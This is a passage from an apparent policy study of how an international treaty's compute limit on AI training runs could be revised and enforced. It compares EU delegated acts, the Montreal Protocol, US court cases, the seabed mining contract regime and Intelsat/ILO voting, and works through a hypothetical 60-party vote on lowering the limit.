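Under Article 51, the Commission must update the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does so by a delegated act, a legal measure that the Commission adopts under a power the EU's legislature has given it. The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the steps:

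1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote.
3. The act enters into force after three months if neither has objected. Either can extend this period by another three months, and both can shorten it by saying that they will not object.

As with tacit acceptance in shipping, a change takes effect under this procedure unless the Parliament or the member governments object. An objection requires a majority of all members of the Parliament (361 of 720) or the votes of 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so France and Germany could not block a change by themselves. If training efficiency triples every year, a fixed limit loosens about 1.3-fold in three months and 1.7-fold in six, far less than it would during most of the international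 procedures.

The Parliament or the Council can also revoke this power from the Commission at any time. Otherwise the power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either of them objects. A large enough majority in either body can therefore stop the Commission from using the power in ways it dislikes, but a few governments cannot.

A new number can stall at the Commission, because nobody can vote on it until the Commission adopts it. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes updating the threshold as a statutory duty, but the AI Act requires an update only "when necessary", which leaves the Commission a lot of room to wait. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled, in a case brought by Sweden, that the Commission had broken the law by missing a deadline for delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. The AI Act sets no deadline for updating the compute threshold,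 so a similar case would be harder to win. A law implementing a compute treaty could avoid the problem by requiring the Commission to adopt the treaty's new number within, say, thirty days.

### Pressure to raise the threshold

The compute threshold in the EU AI Act has not changed since the Act became law. The European Commission's *Article 51* still set it at 10^25 FLOP as of 27 July 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have proposed a replacement.

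The European Commission has received many requests to change its compute threshold for AI models with systemic risk. In January 2025, the French government asked for an update by that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). A lobbying submission in Germany asked for 10^26 FLOP. As of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change, though Bertuzzi reported that month that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

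These requests had a basis in the threshold's purpose and were not simply attempts to weaken the law. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as a way to single out the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. A threshold with that purpose has to rise over time. A regulator worried about what a model can do, rather than how it compares with others, would have good reason to refuse the requests. The Act's default suits such a regulator, because the duties spread to more models if the Commission does nothing.

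TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites media reports that large American and European technology firms also pressed Brussels to ease other parts of the Act. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed many duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as employment and credit assessment, by at least sixteen months. The Commission attributed the delay to missing technical standards, so it is hard to know how much the lobbying contributed. The duties for the largest models stayed on their original timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

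A developer could also challenge a new threshold in court. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the supervision fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok under another law, because the Commission had set the method of calculation through the wrong type of legal act. The court let the fees stand for up to a year while the Commission corrected the mistake. A court could likewise keep a compute limit in force while the Commission corrected an error, but it could also suspend the limit.

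### Methyl bromide and the US courts

The American case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil before planting and that damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol used the adjustment procedure to require industrial countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005. They exempted "critical uses", which they would agree on later.

In March 2004 the parties to the Montreal Protocol allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes of methyl bromide for critical uses in 2005. Up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and imports, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. Their decisions also called on each country to permit new production only where its stocks were insufficient.

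The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued a rule that allowed the full 7,659 tonnes without subtracting available stocks, and let other users draw on those stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the parties' decisions limited what the EPA could allow because the Clean Air Act permits exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". The companies that produced and imported all the methyl bromide in the United States joined the case on the EPA's side, according to Wiley Rein & Fielding (2006), the law firm that represented them.

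The NRDC lost. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Randolph (2006), writing for the court, held that the decisions were "not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts could not enforce them. He reasoned that the Protocol was an "agreement to agree" because it left the conditions for exemptions to later meetings. He compared the Protocol to a treaty with France and Germany on saving fuel. If officials from the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he wrote, nobody would think that American law had changed.

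Randolph also raised a constitutional objection. If the decisions were law, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed the parties to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. He read the statute to avoid this problem, so the court never ruled on whether such a delegation would be unconstitutional. Lawyers noticed the passage immediately, according to Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the holding was "precise and limited".

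In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the United States had an international obligation to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice, but that the judgment was not automatically enforceable in American courts. Under a compute treaty, the US government could likewise be in breach while an American developer remained legally free to continue training above the limit.

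The NRDC case does not settle whether an American court would enforce an adjustment. Both sides accepted that the critical-use decisions were not adjustments, and the Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include adjustments that the parties adopt. Drafters of a compute treaty could therefore make an American court more likely to enforce each new limit by providing that it becomes part of the treaty. But the Senate does not vote on adjustments either, so Randolph's constitutional objection might still apply.

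### A regulator between the treaty and the company

Section 606 of the Clean Air Act avoids much of this difficulty. If the parties change the Montreal Protocol to reduce a chemical faster than the Act requires, the EPA must issue regulations with a stricter schedule, and those regulations then bind companies. Anyone may petition the EPA to act, and it must answer within 180 days.

The EPA used this power to speed up the phase-out of CFCs. The Act originally allowed production until 2000, but in November 1992 the parties brought the end date forward to 1996. The EPA published its final rule just over a year later, in December 1993. The delay did little harm because companies still had two years before the ban. If training efficiency tripled annually, a year's delay in lowering a compute limit would offset almost all of a threefold cut.

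A similar law for compute would be safer from a constitutional challenge if Congress set bounds on the regulator's power in advance, like those a treaty might place on its majority. The regulator would also need to make the final decision itself. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a delegation challenge to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services, partly because the regulator kept control over the private company that helped to run it. That case did not involve decisions by a foreign majority, though, and a law that required the regulator to copy the treaty's number would be more vulnerable.

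Congress can also stop an agency from following a revised international limit. In 1998 it told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide on a schedule "not more stringent than" the Montreal Protocol's as it stood on 21 October that year. The EPA had planned to end production in 2001, so the change gave producers about four more years. Because the provision was tied to that date, the EPA could not use it to follow any later tightening of the Protocol. Congress passed the provision as part of a large spending act, where an industry can easily get help without a separate vote on its product.

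### Three ways to bind an American developer

The United States could implement a lower compute limit by passing a new statute for each change, passing one statute that tracks the treaty's limit, or setting conditions in a licence. The table is based on the assumption that training efficiency triples every year.

| Method | Step needed after the treaty limit changes | Likely delay | Loosening during the delay |
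|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Congress passes a law with the new number | Five years, as with the 2010 IMF reform | 243-fold |
| Statute that follows the treaty | A regulator issues a rule | One year, roughly as with CFCs | 3-fold |
| Licence condition | A regulator notifies licence holders | One month, if the licence allows it | 1.1-fold |

The five-year figure is more a warning than a forecast, since Congress can act within weeks in a crisis. But if a treaty required a new statute for every cut to the limit, Congress would have to act with that urgency every year.

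A new statute has the strongest legal basis, because Congress chooses the number itself instead of delegating the choice. It is also the easiest to block, because opponents can hold up a bill in committee or in either chamber, and 41 of the 100 senators can usually prevent a final vote. California used a version of this method in its 2025 safety law for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A state department recommends updates to the law's definitions each year, but the legislature has to enact them.

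Under the licensing method, Congress would pass one law requiring a licence for large AI data centres or for training runs above, say, 10^22 FLOP. Every licence would require the holder to respect the current treaty limit as notified by the regulator. The Atomic Energy Act similarly makes nuclear licences subject to later changes in the regulator's rules. The draft AI treaties provide for emergency cuts that lapse after thirty days without approval, and licensing is the only one of the three methods likely to be fast enough to apply them. A company that accepted the condition when it applied would find it harder to complain later, although it could argue that it had no real choice.

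If a president created such a system alone, a later president could revoke it. In 2023 President Biden used an executive order to require reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The regime for deep-seabed mining uses contracts between companies and an international body, and these contracts depend less on one government's continued support.

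### Delay through lawsuits and lobbying

A developer could benefit from challenging a new limit in court even if it eventually lost. If the court suspended the limit during the case, the developer could train its model before the ruling, since a run of 10^25 FLOP can take less than two weeks in a large data centre. Congress could reduce this risk by barring runs above the new limit while a case was pending, but the courts might resist a law that restricted their power to grant temporary relief.

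American courts also make it easier to challenge a strict limit than a lax one. A developer that must stop a training run can easily show that the limit harms it. A campaign group that wants the government to enforce a limit has to show that its own members face a real risk. The NRDC failed this test at first, and the court agreed to hear its arguments only after reconsidering the evidence. By then both sides were relying on the same model, which estimated that the EPA's rule gave a person a lifetime chance of between 1 in 129,000 and 1 in 200,000 of getting non-fatal skin cancer. Randolph inferred from this that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop cancer as a result.

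Nobody has a comparably accepted model of the harm from a training run that uses twice the permitted compute, so a court might never hear a campaign group's case. A rival developer that had obeyed the limit would have a better claim because it could point to lost business. Congress could give such companies an explicit right to sue, and their interest in catching violators might make them more persistent than a regulator.

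Companies can also use the courts to protect information. The EPA refused to disclose the size of the national methyl bromide stockpile while a lawsuit over releasing that figure was pending, and Randolph accepted this. The NRDC therefore had to argue, without knowing the total, that the agency had ignored the stocks. AI developers have begun to make similar claims. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing among other things that it would expose trade secrets. A developer could make the same objection if a regulator asked for the training records it needed to set or enforce a compute limit.

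Lobbyists would adapt to whichever method Congress chose. If each revision required a new statute, they would concentrate on a few members of Congress. The industry has the money to do this. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. But money does not always decide the outcome. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had supported it.

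If a regulator made the rule, companies would lobby the agency and the White House, which can delay regulations or appoint officials who don't want to issue them. Licensing would bring a handful of developers into constant contact with the officials who supervised them. The two sides could bargain over exemptions in private, and other governments would struggle to find out what they had agreed. Publishing every licence condition and exemption would help, and would reveal few genuine trade secrets.

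### How China applies treaty rules

China's constitution does not specify whether treaties apply directly in domestic law. Its Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires the state to take "appropriate measures" to implement them, but implementation must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. The government could cite that condition at home to justify ignoring a cut in a compute limit, though it would still be answerable to the other parties.

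China has implemented the ozone treaties mostly through regulations. Under rules that the State Council (China's cabinet) issued in 2010, companies need quotas to produce controlled chemicals. China accepted the Kigali Amendment on HFCs in 2021, and the State Council revised the rules in December 2023 to cover HFCs fully. Once such a system exists, officials can lower a company's quota without going back to the legislature, much as an American regulator could under a licence.

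A Chinese developer would have little chance of stopping a new limit through the courts, which do not hear direct challenges to State Council regulations. Opposition would more likely come from ministries and local governments that want the AI industry to grow. Their opposition would be less visible than American lobbying, and local officials could weaken a limit by not enforcing it.

China's record on CFCs shows that this is a real risk. In 2019 atmospheric scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of an unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. China had banned production of the chemical for most uses several years earlier. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and the emissions fell. A training run releases nothing that a foreign station could measure in this way, so other governments would depend much more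 on inspectors inside Chinese data centres.

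## Deep-sea mining: companies bound by contract

Under most treaties, a new limit binds a company only through its government's laws. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, also signs contracts with mining companies. A company that breaks its contract is directly accountable to the Authority, and either side can take the other to an international court. In return, the company gets strong protection against changes to the contract's terms. In 2025 a business with two such contracts asked the United States, which never joined the regime, for permission to mine.

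### A sponsor and a contract

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, created the Authority, which has about 170 members. Most of its contractors are looking for polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Nobody mines them commercially yet, so the existing contracts cover only exploration.

A company cannot join the Convention. Under Article 153, a state that has joined must sponsor it, and either the company or those who control it must have that state's nationality. The company submits a plan of work, which the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission reviews and the Authority's Council of 36 states must then approve. The approved plan takes the form of a contract. The company must also promise to obey the Authority's rules and accept its control, and the Authority may inspect any installation used for the work.

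An exploration contract lasts 15 years and gives the company exclusive rights to explore an area for particular minerals. The company or the Authority can take a dispute to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which consists of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg.

A compute treaty could work in much the same way. An international agency would license large training runs, the host state would sponsor its developers, and each developer would sign a contract accepting inspection. The agency could then act against a developer for breach of contract even if the host state's legislature had not passed the latest limit into law. It would still need the host state's help to get inspectors into a data centre or collect a fine.

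### What the sponsoring state must do

ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by the Chamber, sets out the sponsor's duties. The Authority's Council requested it at the suggestion of Nauru, a Pacific island state that wanted to sponsor a mining company but feared it could not afford to pay for any damage.

According to the opinion, the sponsoring state must use its own law to make the treaty's rules effective for the company. It must "exercise best possible efforts" to ensure that the company complies, which includes passing suitable laws and enforcing them, but it does not have to guarantee compliance. A state that has done this owes nothing if the company causes damage anyway. The company remains liable, but if it cannot pay, the damage may go uncompensated.

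The effort required of a state can increase without any change to the treaty. The Chamber held that riskier activities require more care, and that measures that were once sufficient may become inadequate in light of new scientific or technological knowledge. Under a similar duty, a host state might have to supervise developers more closely as algorithms improved, even while a veto kept the compute limit unchanged. The state could dispute how much supervision was enough, though, and a court might take years to decide.

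A duty of best efforts also suits mining better than AI. If a government supervises twenty mines properly and one breaks the rules, the harm is probably local. But a single prohibited training run could produce the model that the limit was meant to prevent. A compute treaty would therefore need to let an international body inspect data centres directly, as the Authority can inspect mining installations.

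Poisel (2012), in *Deep Seabed Mining*, notes that the Chamber set the same high standard for rich and poor sponsoring states. A lower standard for poor states would have encouraged companies to choose the least demanding sponsor, much as shipowners can choose which country's flag to fly.

### Whether a new rule binds an old contract

Article 153 of the Convention requires every contract to provide "security of tenure". Under Annex III, the Authority can revise a contract only with the company's consent. If circumstances make the contract unfair or its aims impossible to achieve, the two sides must negotiate, but neither has to agree. The Authority can suspend or end a contract only for serious, persistent and wilful violations, or if the company defies a final ruling.

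Even an amendment to the Convention does not override these protections. Article 155 provided that amendments adopted by a future review conference "shall not affect rights acquired under existing contracts", and a later agreement kept that guarantee for other amendments to the mining rules.

The Authority can nevertheless argue that new rules bind existing contractors, because each promised to obey its rules and decisions. In ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Chamber described a contractor's rights as "derivative of, and inseparable from" the wider legal framework. A new rule on how to report environmental data would probably bind existing contractors. But a rule that halved the area a company could explore would probably need the company's consent, because it would take away something the contract had granted. The Chamber has never decided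 such a case.

If the Authority applied a new rule to an old contract anyway, the company could sue. The Chamber can find that applying the rule to this company breaches the contract, and can award damages. Article 189 does not let it declare the rule invalid, so the rule would remain in force for everyone else.

If a contractor refuses a change, the Council can still issue emergency orders to suspend or adjust operations that threaten serious harm to the marine environment. The original Convention limited these orders to 30 days unless the Council confirmed them by consensus. States later dropped that limit, which resembles the one on emergency cuts in the draft AI treaties. The sponsoring state can also impose stricter environmental laws than the Authority's, or withdraw its sponsorship, in which case the company must find another sponsor or lose the contract. Relying on sponsoring states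 in this way for a compute limit would leave the decision with the host state.

### A licence for 10^25 FLOP when the limit falls to 10^24

Suppose a developer has a five-year licence to train models with up to 10^25 FLOP. After one year, the parties to the treaty cut the general limit to 10^24 FLOP. What happens next depends on the licence:

| Term in the licence | What the developer may train after the cut | What it can claim |
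|---|---|---|
| A fixed number that changes only with its consent | 10^25 FLOP for four more years | Nothing, unless the agency enforces the cut |
| The treaty limit "as revised from time to time" | 10^24 FLOP | Probably nothing |
| A fixed number that the agency may lower if it pays compensation | 10^24 FLOP | Its losses, up to any agreed maximum |

The fixed number is closest to the seabed rules. If training efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10^25 FLOP at the end of the licence would achieve what had required 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP at the time of the cut, which is 810 times the new limit. Only developers without such a licence, probably the smaller ones, would face the full cut. A developer with a licence might lobby for the cut because it would hold back new competitors.

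The second version, which resembles an American nuclear licence, avoids all of this. Developers would object that they could not plan multibillion-dollar investments if the agency could change their terms at any time. This objection is reasonable, but it is stronger for a mining company, because everything it spends on exploring one part of the seabed may be worthless elsewhere. A developer that has to train smaller models can still use its data centre to run existing models or rent it to other companies.

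Compensation might persuade developers to accept a cut, but it would make each cut expensive and give the agency's funders a reason to vote against cuts. It would also pay companies to stop doing something dangerous. A cheaper solution would be to license each training run separately. Most runs take weeks or months, so old licences would soon expire, and the agency could let a run already under way finish under the old limit if it was not too far above the new one.

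### How industrial states got the mining rules rewritten

The 1982 Convention originally gave a majority far more power over the mining system. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a review conference would seek consensus on changes. If it had reached none after five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments, which would bind every party once three-quarters had ratified them. The Convention also capped seabed production and required contractors to sell their technology, on request, to a mining enterprise run by the Authority.

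President Reagan refused to sign the Convention, objecting among other things that amendments could bind the United States without the Senate's approval. Britain and West Germany also did not sign, and most other industrial states signed but did not ratify. By late 1993 the Convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force, almost all of them from developing countries. Without the industrial states, the Authority would have had little money and few companies to regulate.

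In July 1994, a few months before the Convention took effect, the UN General Assembly adopted an Implementation Agreement by 121 votes to none. The Agreement removed the production cap, the duty to sell technology and the review conference's power to amend. The Agreement prevails where it conflicts with the Convention. Any state that has joined the Convention since then has automatically accepted the Agreement too. States that had already joined could sign the Agreement under a simplified procedure, which bound them a year later unless they objected.

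The Agreement also gave groups of states the power to block decisions in the Council. Four seats go to major consumers of the minerals, four to the largest investors in seabed mining and four to major exporters. Each of these groups forms a "chamber", and the developing states elected to the other 24 seats form a fourth. If the Council can't reach consensus, most decisions on substance need two-thirds of the votes and fail if a majority of any chamber opposes them. When all 36 members vote, blocking a decision under the two-thirds rule takes 13 votes, but three are enough if they come from the same four-state chamber.

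This differs slightly from the double majority in the Montreal Protocol, and the difference would matter for a compute limit. Suppose the United States and China were the only host states in their group, and one voted for a cut and the other against. The cut would fail under the Montreal rule, which requires a majority of the group in favor, but it would pass under the seabed rule, because blocking it would require a majority against, meaning both states. A state that wanted its own veto would notice this difference.

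The most important changes are harder to make, because the Council needs consensus to adopt mining rules or to approve amendments to the Convention's part on the seabed. To keep one objector from delaying a decision indefinitely, the Convention requires the Council's president to find out within 14 days of receiving a proposal whether any member will formally object. If one will, a conciliation committee of up to nine members has another 14 days to find a compromise or report the reasons for the objection. Even so, the Authority has been working on rules for commercial mining since 2014, and Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Council postponed them again in July 2026.

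A company's application is much easier to approve than a stricter rule, which a single state can block. If the Commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each chamber. If the Council doesn't decide in time, normally within 60 days, the plan counts as approved and the company may get its contract. A compute treaty that copied both procedures would make it easy to license large training runs and hard to tighten the limit.

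The concessions brought in most of the industrial states. Germany joined in 1994, Japan and France in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. The United States signed the Agreement, which reserved a Council seat for it as the world's largest economy, but the Senate never approved either treaty. The other states had rewritten the regime largely to meet American objections, and they could not reverse the changes when the United States stayed out. Negotiators of a compute treaty could make such concessions expire unless the state that demanded them ratified within, say, three years.

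### The Metals Company turns to the United States

Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian business, have contracts with the Authority. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. Each contract covers about 75,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*.

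In April 2025 President Trump ordered his government to speed up permits for mining in international waters. That month a third subsidiary, The Metals Company USA, applied for a permit under a 1980 American law. The US government treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or navigation, and says it may license its own citizens to do it. In January 2026 the government created a faster procedure, and the company applied again the following day. The requested mining area grew from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, parts of which overlap with the areas in the Authority's contracts, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). This means one subsidiary asked the US for permission to mine seabed that another had contracted with the Authority to explore.

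The Authority reacted slowly. In July 2025 the Council asked for an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations. In early 2026 all 21 contractors replied that they knew of no incidents that might put them in breach. The Commission then sent two of them further questions. It asked NORI whether it had directly or indirectly helped anyone to take seabed resources outside the Convention, and whether it had shared its exploration data. NORI asked for the legal basis of the questions, and in June 2026 both subsidiaries sued, bringing the first contested cases in the Chamber's history.

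NORI wanted the Chamber to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July 2026 the Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions, but let the inquiry continue. By then a year had passed since the Council's request, and the Authority's lawyers had told the judges that "no facts have been established". *Before Exploitation Begins* (Hong, 2026) concludes that the orders preserved the Authority's role as supervisor while adding procedural safeguards.

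NORI's contract was due to expire on 22 July, and the Council extended it that month. PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reports the extension, using Nauru's current name. The Authority may have had little choice while the inquiry was unfinished. Letting the contract lapse would also have ended its most direct legal hold on the group.

The American application has moved faster, although conservation groups sued in September 2026 over the certification of one of the company's exploration applications (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on its main application by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*,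 2026). At least three other companies have applied for American exploration licences.

The Metals Company still wanted to keep its contracts with the Authority, probably as insurance in case an American court or a later president stopped its plans. The contracts also have a commercial value that a compute licence would lack, because the Authority will not let another contractor explore the same area for the same minerals. A developer in a country outside a compute treaty would have no use for a licence unless it came with another benefit, such as access to chips or to customers in the treaty's member states.

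The contracts also bind only the subsidiary that signs them, so the parent company can create another subsidiary in a state outside the regime. An AI developer could do the same by keeping a licensed laboratory in a treaty state and training its largest models elsewhere. A licence could close much of this gap by requiring the parent company to observe the compute limit everywhere and to pay a large deposit, which it would lose if any subsidiary exceeded the limit. Developers would resist, and a parent company based outside the treaty could refuse to sign.

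Other governments can respond in some ways. Article 137 of the Convention forbids parties to recognise rights to minerals taken outside its rules, so a manufacturer in Germany or Japan might hesitate to buy them. Many lawyers also argue that customary law bars the United States from licensing seabed mining alone, because nearly every state has long accepted that the deep seabed belongs to humanity. A compute limit that is revised often could not count on such long-standing acceptance.

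### Votes for companies

Contractors have no vote at the Authority. In July 2026 it decided to admit mining companies as observers, which Greenpeace criticised as giving the industry more influence, according to Ekolist.cz's *Greenpeace*. Two other organisations have given companies or their representatives formal votes.

Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites, had two founding agreements from 1973. Governments signed the first. The second, the Operating Agreement, was open to telecommunications bodies that governments chose, including Comsat, a private American company. These bodies paid for the satellites in proportion to how much they used them, and their votes on the Board of Governors depended on their investment shares. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. A major decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds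 of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their shares.

The second route stopped one or two large investors from blocking everyone else. Suppose twelve developers sat on a similar board and the four largest had 80% of the votes. If three of the four opposed a cut, the other nine could still pass it, but if all four opposed it, only eight would remain and the cut would fail. The rule would stop one company from blocking a cut but not the leading developers acting together, which is the more likely problem with a compute limit.

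Intelsat's investors also all wanted the satellite network to work. They were voting on how to run a business they owned, which became a private company in 2001. Developers voting on a compute limit would instead be deciding how far to restrict themselves.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a closer comparison, because employers vote there on rules that restrain them. Each of its 187 member states sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the annual conference, and all four vote independently. Adopting a labour treaty takes two-thirds of the votes cast, so employers, with a quarter of the delegates, cannot block one alone.

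If forty states used this system for a compute limit, there would be 160 votes. A cut would need 107, and 54 could block it. The forty developer delegates would need 14 more votes to block a cut, which they could get from seven governments. Their votes would make it much easier for a host state that opposed the cut to assemble a blocking minority.

A labour treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so an employer who loses the vote can still lobby against ratification at home. If a vote on a compute limit bound every party immediately, developers would have more reason to use their votes to block the limit, and they could also use their votes to obstruct enforcement. In 2012 the ILO's employers were in dispute with the workers over the right to strike and would not agree on a list of countries whose compliance the conference would examine, and the conference examined no individual cases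 that year.

In return for this power, companies bring practical knowledge and may comply more willingly with rules they helped to write. The vote's own contribution is hard to measure. The parties to the Montreal Protocol got such knowledge from industry experts without giving companies a vote. The Authority's contracts already require contractors to submit data and accept inspection. These duties don't guarantee candid answers, as the 21 identical assurances in 2026 suggest, but a vote would do little to fix that.

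A developer's best claim is to a fair hearing, because it may know of errors in the evidence for lowering a compute limit and has a lot to lose if the agency ignores them. A compute treaty could give each licensed developer thirty days to submit its training records and comment on a proposed limit. If a developer withheld its records, the agency could assume that the developer's efficiency had improved at the fastest plausible rate. This would give the developer a reason to disclose them and keep it from delaying the decision by staying silent.

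## One proposed cut in a compute limit under each rule

Suppose a treaty with 60 parties prohibits training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and the parties vote on lowering the limit to 10^24. Three-quarters of them support the cut, but the United States and China, which host the most computing power, do not. Under most of the rules discussed so far, the cut would fail. If parties could opt out, it would pass but apply to only 8% of the parties' computing power. If the cut took effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop it, it would bind all 60, including the United States and China.

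### How the parties divide

Ten of the parties are host states. Four of them support the cut and six oppose it.

| | Host states | Other states | All parties | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the cut | 4 | 41 | 45 | 8% |
| Against the cut | 6 | 9 | 15 | 92% |

The earlier estimate gave the United States 75% of the total and China 15%. Suppose those shares still hold, the other four hosts against the cut have 0.5% each, the four hosts in favour have 2% each, and the remaining 50 states have almost nothing. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's, which would make the American share nearly 85% and China's about 5%. The result under each rule would be the same with either split.

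A tenfold cut sounds drastic, but if training efficiency triples every year, it only cancels the gains of about 25 months.

### The result under each rule

In this example, every state opposing the cut votes against it and also uses any right to object or opt out. The last column shows what happens if two of the small hosts change sides, which makes the vote 47 to 13.

| Rule | What the cut needs | 45 in favour | 47 in favour |
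|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All 60 parties | Fails | Fails |
| Two-state veto | The United States and China | Fails | Fails |
| Weighted voting | 85% of votes, by compute | Fails with 8% | Fails with 9% |
| Montreal Protocol, original test | 40 parties with at least half the compute | Fails on compute | Fails on compute |
| Montreal Protocol, present test | 40 parties, with a majority of hosts and a majority of the rest | Fails with 4 of 10 hosts | Passes with 6 of 10 hosts |
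| MARPOL objection rule | 40 votes, then no objection by 20 parties or by half the compute | Fails after adoption | Fails after adoption |
| Individual opt-outs | 40 votes | Passes, covering 8% of compute | Passes, covering 9% |
| Reversed default | Fewer than 40 votes to stop it | Takes effect, with 15 votes to stop it | Takes effect, with 13 |

The supporters have more than the two-thirds majority that several of these rules require. They lose wherever a rule also counts compute, gives the hosts a separate vote or lets a single state refuse. Under MARPOL's rule, they would win the vote on adoption, and the 15 objectors would be five short of the one-third of parties needed to block the cut by number. But those 15 have 92% of the compute, which replaces shipping tonnage in this example, so their objection would succeed, and the United States could stop the cut alone.

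With opt-outs, the 45 supporters' 8% of compute is still enough for large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If the parties had all of them and the chips were spread in the same proportions as compute, the supporters would have about 1.6 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about twelve days on 10,000 H100s. The cut would therefore stop some projects, although their developers could still move them to any of the six hosts that had opted out.

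The council in the book's draft treaty is harder to predict, because ten of its fifteen members are elected. If its members split in the same proportion as the parties, they would approve the cut by about eleven votes to four, and the cut would bind all 60 states. The four opponents could prevent the vote by persuading two other members to stay away with them.

### When two small hosts change sides

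The two extra hosts change the result only under the current Montreal test. The United States and China would then have to accept a tenfold cut because two states that together hold 1% of the compute had changed their minds. The cut would also pass if three of the small hosts abstained instead, because the test counts only states that are present and voting, and four of the remaining seven hosts are a majority.

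If a single host in the new majority changed back, the hosts would split five to five and the cut would fail. The United States would probably put heavy pressure on whichever government looked weakest, as it did when it threatened supporters of the charge on shipping emissions. Under the seabed regime's version of the test, the cut would pass on a tie, so the United States would have to win back two hosts.

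The definition of a host matters as much as these votes. If the treaty counted only states with at least 1% of the compute as hosts, the four small opponents would drop out, leaving six hosts, and the original cut would pass the hosts' vote by four to two.

### Blocking power, duties and companies

The next table applies each rule to the 60-party treaty. "Comply or leave" means that the outvoted state has no right to refuse the new limit while it remains a party.

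| Rule | Who can block a cut | What an outvoted state owes | Default outcome | How the limit reaches companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention default | Nobody, but each state decides for itself | Nothing new | Old limit | National law |
| Unanimity | Any party | No state can be outvoted | Old limit | National law |
| Two-state veto | The United States or China | Comply or leave | Old limit | National law and on-site inspectors from both states |
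| Council majority | Eight of 15 members, or six who stay away | Comply, or disable most AI chips and leave | Old limit | National law and international monitoring |
| 85% weighted voting | The United States | Comply or leave | Old limit | National law |
| Montreal, original test | The United States, or any 21 parties | Comply or leave | Old limit | National law; trade limits on states outside |
| Montreal, present test | Any five hosts, or any 21 parties | Comply or leave | Old limit | National law; trade limits on states outside |
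| MARPOL objection rule | The United States, or any 20 parties | Comply or opt out | Old limit until adoption; afterwards silence is consent | National law; checks in foreign ports for ships |
| Individual opt-outs | Any 21 parties before adoption, nobody afterwards | Comply or opt out | Old limit until adoption; afterwards silence is consent | National law |
| Reversed default | Any 40 parties | Comply or leave | New, lower limit | National law |
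| Seabed-style contracts | Any member of the council that makes the rules | Enforce new rules, though existing licences may keep old terms | Old limit | Contract, supported by national law |

The last column varies much less than the others, because every rule depends at least partly on national law.

Combining rules would not necessarily help. Under a treaty with both a reversed default and individual opt-outs, the cut would take effect automatically, but the six opposing hosts could opt out, so it would again cover 8% of compute.

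### Whether an outvoted host has agreed

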